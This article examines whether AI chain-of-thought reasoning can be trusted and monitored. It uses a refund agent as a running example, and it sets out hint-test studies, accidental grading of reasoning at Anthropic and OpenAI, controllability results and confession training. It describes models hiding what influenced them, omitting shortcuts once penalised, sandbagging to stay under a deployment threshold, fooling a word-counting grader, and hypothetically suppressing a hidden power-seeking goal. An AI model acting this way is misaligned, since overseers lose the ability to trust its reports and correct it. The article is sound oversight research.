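OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6% when it judged whether film reviews were positive, which gives 0.87. For GPT-5.4 the score was zero, because almost any sentence alone produced the same verdict. Necessity varied widely between models and tasks:

| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Necessity, school maths |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |
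| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like GPT-5.4's on film reviews decoration. On maths problems, Kimi got 2% right when it had to answer at once and 96% when it could reason first, yet deleting any one sentence of its reasoning hardly ever changed the answer. They call this scaffolding, and conclude that people can trust such a model's answers but not its explanations.

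That conclusion seems too strong. Suppose the refund agent writes that the order is 34 days old, that the limit is 30 days, and that it must therefore refuse. If someone deletes the sentence about the order's age, the agent can read the date in the order again and still refuse. The test would then score that sentence as unnecessary, even though it gave a true reason.

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) compared a step-removal score with human labels on reasoning from two open models. Given one faithful and one unfaithful example, the score ranked them correctly only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers' explanation is that a model that has solved a problem can solve it again when a step is missing, while a rationalisation built around one answer fails without that step. Human labels are an unreliable standard, because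 people can't tell whether reasoning is faithful just by reading it. But the score also did worse than chance on a separate set of cases where the researchers had planted the hints themselves and so knew more about what had changed the answer.

A model prompted to act as judge did better, ordering 78% of pairs correctly across the full set of labelled examples. It was much less accurate when the answer was wrong (68%) than when it was right (83%), and 69% of the unfaithful reasoning came with wrong answers. This limits its use to auditors, who usually open a log because something has gone wrong.

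Corrupting a step avoids part of the redundancy problem, because the reasoning now leads to a different answer. In *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Saffarini planted errors in the reasoning of eleven OpenAI and Anthropic models. Their answers followed the corrupted reasoning in 56.1% of 1,320 trials, with rates of 67–69% for the newest models and 35–42% for the smallest. It is hard to say whether a higher or lower rate is better, since a careful model should notice a planted error and ignore it. But when Saffarini asked whether a corrupted text contained an error, the models spotted it only 4.1% of the time with a clue and 1.5% without. A company that has a model check its agent's logged reasoning shouldn't assume that the model will catch a false step.

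### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think that hint tests have given written reasoning an undeservedly bad reputation. A network's computation runs in parallel across millions of numbers, so any paragraph about it must leave things out. An account that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. The title is a reply to Barez and colleagues, who had estimated that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret models, and who argued against the practice.

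Hint tests labelled at least 80% of the reasoning in the main experiments unfaithful, but tests that removed the reasoning, or made the model unlearn a step, showed that much of it still affected the answer. For some models, over half of the reasoning labelled unfaithful passed one of these other tests. The evidence comes mostly from small open models.

The researchers also ran the same question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 runs mentioned the professor reached almost 90% for one small Google model and stayed below 50% for the other two models in that experiment. With metadata or visual hints, extra runs made little difference for any of the three.

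Finally, they separated the influence that passes through the written reasoning from the influence that goes around it. Write `x` for the question, `x_h` for the question with the hint, `c` and `c_h` for the reasoning the model produces in each case, and `p` for the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Then:

`direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)`

`indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)`

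To measure the indirect effect, researchers give the model the question without the hint, but with the reasoning it wrote when the hint was present. If the hinted answer becomes more likely, the reasoning carried the hint's influence even though it never mentioned the professor. Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect in all their main experiments with that hint, so the reasoning helped produce the answer rather than just justifying it afterward.

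*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how this can happen. Reasoning involves many small choices about what to consider next, and a hint can nudge those choices while each step still sounds plausible. The refund agent might look up the 30-day rule first and never check the exceptions policy. Every sentence in its log would be true and would have led to the refusal.

This is a good argument for keeping the reasoning, but the log still doesn't explain why the customer lost her money, because it omits what she wants to know about. The repeated runs don't help her much either, because the log contains only one run. If each run has a 10% chance of mentioning the note, there is about an 81% chance that at least one of 16 runs mentions it, but still a 90% chance that the single logged run omits it.

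### Tasks that need written reasoning

Results are more hopeful when the hints are harder to use. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that a model can hide an influence only if the influence is simple enough to use without writing anything down, because hard tasks force the model to write down its intermediate steps.

METR tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. Its researchers replaced multiple-choice questions with maths problems that had whole-number answers, and kept only problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten, so a right answer almost certainly came from the hint. They wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. In a hard one, the expected answer might be the number of letters and spaces in a certain Latin phrase plus 4,002. They measured difficulty by how often the model could decode the hint when it had to answer immediately.

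In 21,272 runs with hints that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, they found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the hint nor showed the steps of decoding it. This standard is looser than Anthropic's, because a model that showed the calculation would pass even if it gave a false account of where the calculation came from. Under the strict standard, which requires the model to say that it used the hint, the reasoning was unreliable even on hard hints.

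They also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning without the hint and decide whether the model had really solved the problem. It caught 99.3% of cases where a model used a hint and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. It did nearly as well on easy hints that the reasoning never mentioned, because an answer to a hard problem looks suspicious without a derivation. Expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide what they were doing from o3, without success.

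Dhoot and colleagues repeated the comparison on their eleven newer models. When a hint required a calculation, silent following fell close to chance for most of them. GPT-5.5's rate dropped from 38 points above chance to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the hard hints, but nearly always said so. However, models differ in what they find hard. Most of them needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 barely needed it. As models improve, they will presumably be able to do more without writing it down.

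### What one logged reason is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the staff note tipped a particular refusal, and then reads the agent's reasoning. If the reasoning doesn't mention the note, how much that tells the auditor depends on how often it would have mentioned a note that mattered. With mention rate `m`, and assuming that the agent never blames a note that made no difference:

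`chance that the note tipped it = 0.2 × (1 − m) / (0.2 × (1 − m) + 0.8)`

| Mention rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance that the note tipped it, if the reasoning is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's study | 16% |
| 54% | The professor hint in Young's tests | 10% |
| 90% | The most open model in Young's tests | 2% |
| Over 99.9% | METR's hard hints, on its looser standard | Less than 0.1% |

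At 25%, reading the reasoning barely changes the auditor's mind. A late refund is an easy decision, so it is probably close to that end of the table. METR describes a similar case, in which a model takes a protected characteristic into account when it reviews a CV and its reasoning may not show it.

Gema and colleagues measured how much seeing the reasoning helps a reviewer who already has the context and the answer. Without the reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna was moderately good at telling answers tailored to a preference from untailored ones. With the reasoning, it did slightly better when the preference came from the user, but not detectably better when the preference came from a tool. A weaker reviewing model gained a little in both cases.

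For quick decisions like these, a shop learns more by changing the input than by collecting reasons. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a way to do this as part of the decision. If the explanation doesn't credit a hint, software removes the hint and the model answers again. The refund agent would have to decide without the note unless its explanation credited the note. The guarantee holds only if the model always gives the same answer to the same input and the software correctly checks whether the explanation credits the hint. Someone also has to know which piece of information to suspect.

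On long tasks, by contrast, an agent that wanted to move money without permission and hide the evidence across several systems would probably have to plan in writing, so a log of its raw reasoning would be very useful to an investigator. This requires the agent to keep writing its plans in plain language, and training can change that if developers let the reasoning affect the score.

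## OpenAI and Anthropic models whose reasoning was graded by accident

Developers who want to rely on a model's chain of thought try to keep it hidden from whatever scores the model in training. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had failed to do this for several released models. Nobody has shown that either mistake did much damage. But a company that stores its agents' reasoning has more chances to repeat the mistake, because the text is available to anyone who builds a training set or a grader.

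### From the log to the training run

A stored log affects what later models write only if someone uses it to train a model or to decide which model to use.

The most obvious way is through ratings. Suppose the shop's staff give each refund decision a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and their screen shows the agent's reasoning next to its reply. They mark down a good reply because the reasoning calls the customer difficult. If the supplier trains the agent on those ratings, it will make such remarks less often, whether or not staff notes still influence its refund decisions.

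Fine-tuning on approved transcripts has a similar effect without any scores. The shop might pick 5,000 exemplary cases from its log and train the next agent to imitate them. If compliance staff have already removed every case whose reasoning mentions a staff note, the new agent learns only from reasoning that never mentions one.

Accidental grading of reasoning is easiest to overlook when it happens through an automated grader. Developers often use a language model as the grader, and the simplest setup gives it the whole record of an attempt. Unless someone removes the chain of thought first, it can affect the score even when the grader's instructions don't mention it.

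A company can also select for good-looking reasons when it chooses which version of an agent to release. If it trains four versions and releases the one with the tidiest log because the legal department prefers it, it has selected for tidy reasons without scoring them in training. This pressure is much weaker, since choosing among four versions conveys far less information than scoring millions of attempts, but it recurs with every release.

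A log of a model's reasoning puts no training pressure on that reasoning if the log is never used in training, however long the company keeps it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares an ungraded chain of thought to a private space where nobody punishes the model for "thought crimes". An auditor can read this reasoning without affecting it, as long as the auditor's opinion never reaches the people or programs that train the model.

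### Why punishing admissions favours silence

Suppose a developer trains a refund agent on practice requests and scores it on how quickly it closes them. The agent can score 1.0 by refusing every late request without reading the exceptions policy. Handling requests properly takes longer and scores 0.4 on average. The replies look alike, but the agent sometimes admits in its chain of thought that it skipped the policy, so the developer subtracts 0.5 for each admission.

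Say that ten practice attempts include four with proper work, five with an admitted shortcut and one with a silent shortcut. The average score is:

`(4 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.0) / 10 = 0.51`

Only the silent shortcut scores above average, so training makes only that behaviour more likely. The developer wanted fewer shortcuts but is now training the agent to take them without mentioning them in its reasoning. Without the penalty, the average would be 0.76 and all six shortcuts would score above it. The agent would still learn to take shortcuts, but it would keep mentioning them in its reasoning.

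The developer could instead have an employee rework a sample of the cases from scratch, without seeing the reasoning. If this catches 35% of shortcuts and each one caught costs 2 points, a shortcut is worth:

`1.0 − 0.35 × 2 = 0.3`

| What the agent does | No penalty | 0.5 off for admitted shortcuts | Independent check, 2 off if caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper work | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, admitted in the reasoning | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
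| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Proper work now scores higher than shortcuts, and a model gains nothing by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning. But if the employee reads the reasoning, leaving the shortcut out does improve the score. If reading it raised the catch rate for admitted shortcuts to 60%, those shortcuts would score −0.2, while unmentioned ones would still score 0.3.

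The check also has little margin for error. It has to catch more than 30% of shortcuts and rarely flag proper work. If it wrongly flagged 5% of proper work, the score for proper work would drop to 0.3 as well.

Real models can behave like the agent in the example. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model's incriminating thoughts can teach it to leave them out while it continues to misbehave.

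### Anthropic's 8%

Anthropic disclosed its mistake in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, meaning complete practice attempts, the scoring system had access to the model's chain of thought. The same technical error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects this and earlier incidents. (Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, and CoT stands for chain of thought.)

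According to a description quoted in a reader's comment below the article, the error occurred in tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, in office work, and in a small set of science and engineering problems. A refund agent that looks up orders and opens customer files does work much like the first two.

Anthropic had already found a different error in Opus 4.6's training, which exposed the model's reasoning to grading in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed during training, apparently because the company hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

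Redwood guesses that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It thinks that inspecting what the scoring system received in 100 random episodes would probably have revealed the 8% error. At that rate, 100 random episodes would include no faulty one only about 0.02% of the time (0.92^100). The same inspection would miss the rarer error 99% of the time.

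Redwood also suggests an automated test that could run on a large scale, in which software changes only the chain of thought in a random episode and checks whether the score changes. This is the staff-note test applied to the grader. Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with a few hours of work, and that a couple of weeks would have been enough to build a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks before training. It adds that protecting the chain of thought hadn't been a priority because Anthropic's risk report didn't rely on it much.

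It is unclear how much the exposure changed the models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, largely because of Anthropic's training but mostly not because of these accidents. Greenblatt suspects the main cause is that Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between its thinking and its replies, so training on the replies carries over to the thinking.

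Greenblatt also expects pressure on the chain of thought to mainly change text the model doesn't need to write, such as a passing remark about a staff note.

### OpenAI's 1.5%

In the article about Anthropic, Redwood congratulated OpenAI on apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same mistake. It had built software to detect training on chains of thought, scanned its past training runs and found graders that could read the reasoning of several recent models. These graders graded 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's practice attempts.

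In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had named this model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, as the first for which the company would publish a new measure of how well models control their reasoning. The announcement also repeated OpenAI's commitment not to put direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Whoever wrote that presumably believed it, since the company learned otherwise only by inspecting the training runs.

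OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its findings before publishing them. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* goes through the evidence that the accidental grading did little harm.

OpenAI first compared graders that had access to the chain of thought with graders that didn't. The two groups agreed with each other about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly, so seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores.

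It also checked whether the models had become harder to monitor. OpenAI had introduced its tests for this in December 2025: 13 evaluations in which a second model reads the first one's reasoning and predicts something about its behaviour, such as whether it cheated or used a hint. The score combines two rates:

`monitorability = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared`

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores about 0.86, and one that flags everything scores zero. The affected models' scores stayed fairly constant during the training stages in which graders saw the reasoning. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

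OpenAI also ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one used more graded samples than the training of any of the released models did, and none changed the properties OpenAI measured.

Outsiders can repeat part of this work. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of OpenAI's test data, along with code for computing the score (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026). But outsiders need a model whose raw reasoning they can read, which rules out the models that OpenAI hosts.

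### Omissions too rare to measure

Redwood accepted most of this, writing that the evidence removed 80% of the extra worry it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. If seeing the reasoning had strongly affected the graders, or if the models' reasoning had become much less informative, OpenAI's tests would very likely have shown it.

The rest of the worry concerns things that a model mentions very rarely. Redwood asks the reader to imagine that a model has a hidden goal of gaining power and mentions it in 0.1% of the graded attempts. The grader marks down those attempts and no others. Over the course of training, the model stops mentioning the goal but keeps it. The share of all attempts involved would be tiny:

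`1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 15 attempts in a million`

(The review gives ten times this figure, apparently by mistake.) Comparing graders wouldn't reveal such an effect. If graders with slightly different instructions disagree on 3% of attempts, nobody can rule out that the reasoning changes another 1%, let alone 0.1%. The monitorability score would stay the same too, because the model would reason about everything else as before.

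Even fifteen attempts in a million could matter because the training runs are so large. Redwood guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning might have involved ten trillion tokens, or pieces of words. If the reasoning swayed the affected graders 1% of the time, the equivalent of up to 1.5 billion tokens of training would have put pressure on what the model writes about its own thinking. Redwood thinks this is plausibly more than in almost all the research on how quickly such pressure does damage. OpenAI's own experiments partly address this concern, but they tested properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and rare admissions might disappear at a different speed.

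Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the grading made the models suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or other worrying things. Even if it did, Redwood expects that a model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. Investigators would mainly lose earlier clues that something was wrong with the model's goals.

The shop could have the same problem with much less at stake. Its agent might mention staff notes in one case out of a thousand before an update and never after it. The average score for how informative its reasoning is would look the same. To notice the change, someone would have to search the logs from before and after the update for mentions of staff notes.

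The strength of OpenAI's case also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Its staff told Redwood they thought the hidden-goal scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. The amount of reinforcement learning, which Redwood considers the most important fact missing from the post, is commercially sensitive. Redwood found the post very reasonable for a reader who gives the company the benefit of the doubt, but "absolutely not convincing" for one who suspects it of presenting evidence selectively.

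After Redwood complained in its first draft that crucial information was missing, OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. This resembles accountability as Bovens defines it, in which an actor explains itself to a forum that can ask questions. But OpenAI chose Redwood as the forum, and Redwood could impose no consequences beyond publishing its opinion.

Redwood also doubts that accidental grading is the biggest threat to honest reasoning. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so the new models can inherit problems from the old. Training on final answers can also affect the reasoning. Redwood thinks either could plausibly matter more than accidental grading in 1.5% of attempts, and that campaigners who focus on stopping accidental grading might achieve less than they hope.

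### Writing for an audience

Training can change a model's reasoning even if the model cannot adjust that reasoning for a reader. Researchers call the ability to make such adjustments controllability, and they measure it by giving models instructions about their own reasoning. Controllability also matters for permanent logs, because an agent may learn from its instructions that the company keeps everything it writes.

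Chen, McCarthy and colleagues built more than 13,000 such tasks for *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, the research behind OpenAI's March announcement. A model might have to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning, or reason entirely in lower-case letters. The controllability score is the share of reasoning texts that meet the task's constraint.

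The 13 models tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its reasoning 2.7% of the time and instructions about its final answers 61.9% of the time. The models seemed to understand the instructions, and often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking one but continued to do so.

Larger models scored somewhat higher, and models that thought for longer scored lower. One small open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten as it learned maths through reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised scores slightly.

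These results suggested that most models at the time had little ability to clean up their reasoning for an auditor, even if they knew it was being logged. But an instruction to avoid a word is only a proxy for a motive to hide something. It's hard to work through a genetics problem without the word "chromosome", while a refund agent doesn't need the word "difficult" to do its job. OpenAI warned that low controllability doesn't guarantee useful reasoning, since direct training pressure could still make it less useful.

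Newer models have much more control over their reasoning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives scores for reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while Astra managed 60.9%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found the same trend with a different test. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, says the researchers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still found it hard to sustain when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI tested models only with explicit instructions and gave no figures on how often they do this in ordinary use.

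### Why models are becoming harder to monitor

In December 2025 OpenAI was fairly optimistic about monitorability, which had risen at first in two of its large reinforcement learning runs and then hardly changed. Models that thought for longer were easier to monitor, and reading models' reasoning was far more effective than looking only at their actions and answers. The exceptions included a test of whether the reasoning reveals that a model is trying to please the user, where monitorability was very low. OpenAI cautioned that two training runs were not much evidence and that larger ones might turn out differently.

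Eleven months later, the company expected monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two rough indicators of the problem, controllability and how much a model can do without written reasoning. The researchers found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can each increase controllability.

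The first result seems to contradict the March experiment, in which reinforcement learning made a model's controllability collapse. But the March result came from one small model trained on maths, whereas commercial models are trained on many kinds of task. Some of these tasks may well reward following detailed instructions, and this could carry over to the model's reasoning.

A company that fine-tunes a new agent on an old agent's logged transcripts is training it on model-generated text. The second result, from OpenAI, suggests that this could make the new agent better at shaping its reasoning, even if nobody selected the transcripts for how they read.

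OpenAI also found that models can do more without written reasoning if their base model, the version before any task-specific training, predicts text better. Developers measure this with perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the text. Some changes to a model's architecture also let it do more without written reasoning. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all the leading laboratories to publish their own figures. If the link holds, the problem is hard to avoid, because lowering perplexity is one of the main ways to make models more capable.

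AISI tried to measure how much models can do without written reasoning by having them answer maths problems without showing any working. It rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model AISI tested reached about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates, and AISI had warned in Astra's system card that an earlier estimate might be too high because some of the problems may have been in the model's training data.

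*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these figures, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points out that investigators also need these properties after an incident, to understand what happened.

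None of the earlier models in AISI's test could solve a 20-minute maths problem without writing out their working, but Astra can. This weakens the most reassuring result from the hint tests, that models hardly ever hide a hint if they need written reasoning to use it. Moving money through several systems is a different kind of task, and nobody has shown that a model could plan it without writing anything down. But a company can't assume that its next agent will need to write down its plans for a task just because last year's agent did.

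### Getting more out of the reasoning

Companies can respond to this in a few ways without punishing what a model writes. OpenAI found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can often match a larger model that thinks briefly, and is easier to monitor. The tradeoff is more computing or slightly worse performance, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. A shop that handles a few hundred late refunds a month could probably accept that.

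OpenAI also tried asking models a follow-up question after they had finished, such as whether they had used a hint, while their earlier reasoning was still available to them. This made the models easier to monitor, especially if they had thought only briefly the first time. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought, because models were less forthcoming in their answers. A manager who asks an agent to explain itself and receives only the answer would therefore get less of this benefit.

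A more ambitious idea is to train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's own answer. The reward is based on mutual information:

`information = uncertainty about the answer before reading the reasoning − uncertainty after reading it`

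Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried this extra training on three models whose reasoning had become less useful. The first had learned to write very short reasoning, the second had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on documents that made its reasoning less useful. All three became easier to monitor. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe answers by models without these problems.

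This deliberately grades reasoning, but it avoids the problem in the refund example because the grade doesn't depend on whether anyone approves of what the model wrote. Training uses no monitor, so the model can't learn to write reasoning that satisfies one.

Rewarding reasoning that helps a reader predict the outcome still wouldn't get the staff note into the log. Suppose the agent refuses half of all late requests, so a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about the outcome. If the agent writes "past the 30-day limit, so refuse", it removes that uncertainty and earns the full reward. Adding that the note tipped the decision would earn nothing more, because the reader already knows the outcome. To reward the agent for mentioning the note, the developer would have to grade whether its account is true and complete, which requires training cases where the real cause is known.

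## Training models to report truthfully on themselves

Penalising a model for admitting a shortcut encourages it to stay silent about shortcuts. OpenAI tried to avoid this by having the model write a second text, called a confession, after its answer and scoring that text only for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents the method as a proof of concept. Two other research groups trained models to reveal more in their chain of thought, without targeting the final answer.

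### One reward for the task, another for the report

After the refund agent refuses a request, a system message would ask it for a three-part report. The agent would list every instruction its answer should have followed, including unstated ones, say whether the answer followed each one, and mention any uncertainties or close calls. A second model would score the report, and that score would be used to train only the agent's reporting.

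The refund agent from the earlier example scored 1.0 for refusing without reading the exceptions policy and 0.4 on average for proper work. Suppose a truthful report scores 1.0, and the judge catches 60% of false reports and gives them nothing. A false report then scores 0.4 on average:

| What the agent does | Task score | Report score |
|---|---|---|
| Proper work, truthful report | 0.4 | 1.0 |
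| Shortcut, admitted | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shortcut, denied | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Admitting the shortcut doesn't lower the agent's task score, which is 1.0 either way. But the shortcut still beats proper work, so the agent will keep taking it. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. To discourage shortcuts, the developer needs a separate check that doesn't use the report.

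### How the judge recognises honesty

The judge usually has no independent record of what happened. It scores whether the list of instructions is complete, the analysis is accurate and the report covers the uncertainties. OpenAI assumes that a true account backed by evidence is easier to write than a false one that convinces the judge.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, illustrate this with a programming task. The model has a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating pays. The judge of the confession may be just as easy to fool. But a model that cheated can point to the line of code where it did so, and the judge can check that line. Training therefore favours honesty whenever:

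`chance that the judge accepts a true admission > chance that it accepts a false denial`

OpenAI tested the idea with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and this increasingly fooled the judge. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model reported nearly all its failures.

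A staff note is harder to verify. If the agent reports that only the refund policy affected its decision, the judge has no line of code to check and will probably accept a false statement about as often as a true one. A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues raised the general problem that an assurance that everything is fine is as hard to verify as the original answer.

*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between AI agents, tested whether models could judge work from a report alone. It gave nine models 30 pairs of identically worded reports, one about sound work and one about defective work. No model approved the honest reports more often than the false ones. Because the wording was identical, the models needed outside evidence to tell them apart.

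### What the confessions revealed and left out

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on unfamiliar tasks that tempted it to cheat, scheme, make things up or ignore instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unreported must be higher. If the model had broken instructions in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to report 11% of its violations.

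OpenAI gives no headline rate for false admissions, but says that errors in confessions are mostly honest confusion. In the follow-up by Barak and colleagues, which used a somewhat improved version of the training, models that had behaved well mostly said so or didn't raise the subject, even before training. Llama-3.3-70B was less reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that it falsely confessed to each of four traits, such as inventing citations, on 17.5–20% of 40 questions, while two Qwen models did so on 0–2.5%. A company that permanently logged Llama's confessions would therefore record some faults that never occurred.

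Training mainly helped when the model had misbehaved, making it more likely to report a failure outright, where before it had often said it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and then gave wrong answers. In most of the apparent failures to report this, it admitted the wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it gave them to stay under the threshold. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but they are serious failures for a record of reasons because the model omitted its reason.

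Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to the monitor in OpenAI's monitorability tests. In many of the tests, the monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought. The researchers don't find this surprising, since some of the tests measure whether the monitor can tell that a hint or bias influenced an answer, and confessions are about broken instructions. The shop could therefore use a confession to learn that its agent skipped a required approval, but a confession would be much less useful for finding out whether a staff note influenced a refusal.

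OpenAI found that confessions work even when the model answers without any written reasoning, so a company could still log them if its supplier withholds the raw chain of thought.

### Faults the model doesn't recognise

OpenAI says that almost all missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. More honesty training won't fix the second problem. The judge rewards the model for reporting what it believes it did, so a report can be honest and still unfaithful. If the agent can't detect the note's effect on its decision, "I applied the 30-day limit" is the most honest report it can give.

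Models are often poor at finding their own mistakes. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro assessed their own answers that an automated check had accepted, some of them wrongly. Given one right and one wrong answer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would rank the right one higher about 62% of the time and MiMo-v2.5-Pro about 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A judge can catch a fault the model missed only if the judge has better information, such as the result of a hidden test. For the refund agent, the developer could plant staff notes in some practice cases, rerun each case without the note, and tell the judge whether the decision changed. OpenAI designed its judge to work without such information so that it could train confessions on every kind of task. Adding a small share of cases with known causes would give up little of that advantage.

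The wording of the request also affects what a model reports. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may confess honestly to what developers ask about and stay silent on what they didn't think to ask. If no instruction forbids using staff notes, a report organised around instructions has no obvious place to mention them. The shop would do better to ask directly whether anything in the file besides the dates affected the decision.

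### When an admission has consequences

OpenAI kept the two rewards separate throughout training. A company that stores confessions for years will have many reasons to link the two. It might retrain the agent to avoid whatever the agent has confessed to, or choose the version that confesses least. In the example above, if each admission lowered the report's score by more than 0.6 points, a false denial would score better than the truth.

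Using confessions only to find and fix faulty training tasks would still create a weaker version of this pressure, because training would keep rewarding the shortcuts the model never confesses to.

OpenAI's results don't cover these situations. Some evidence comes from a related method, which trains a model on example conversations where it admits factual errors. *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) found that this training also made models reveal hidden objectives when questioned. Detection reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed objectives and no false alarms, while the untrained model lied and scored 0.

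Chaurasia, Tan and Li looked at what happens when the model is under pressure to hide its mistakes. They trained GPT-4.1 in two ways, using either wrong answers that it would never give or its own real mistakes. Then they instructed it to argue for an answer and conceal any error. They subtracted the rate at which it confessed to right answers from the rate at which it confessed to wrong ones:

| Wrong answers used in training | Difference in confession rates under pressure | Errors on questions the original model got right |
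|---|---|---|
| Answers the model would never give | 48 points | 48% |
| The model's own mistakes | 5 points, the same as with no training | 11% |

The first method produced a model whose honesty partly survived the pressure, but the model was too unreliable to use. The second model confessed readily when it wasn't told to hide anything, so it would have looked honest in an ordinary test. The experiment covers one model and mostly one training run, and instructions to conceal are only a stand-in for blame or retraining. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a controlled study of models reporting their own failures, looks at training directly and describes this reporting as unstable under reinforcement learning.

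*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the reporter from the agent more thoroughly by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its normal work. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the agent behaves. The separation wouldn't stop someone from later training the reporter to make fewer embarrassing admissions.

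### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the decision

Bakker and Anwar and their co-authors, whose extra training rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the output, estimate that quantity from several attempts at the same prompt. The software compares how probable each output is after its own reasoning and after the group's reasoning on average. Leaving out an adjustment for length, the reward is:

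`reward = log2(chance of the decision after its own reasoning / average chance across the group)`

Suppose the refund agent handles the same late request four times. In two attempts, it focuses on the 30-day limit in its chain of thought and then has a 90% chance of refusing. In the other two, it focuses on the exceptions policy and then has a 10% chance of refusing. The average chance of a refusal is 50%.

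| Reasoning | Decision | Chance after this reasoning | Average chance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
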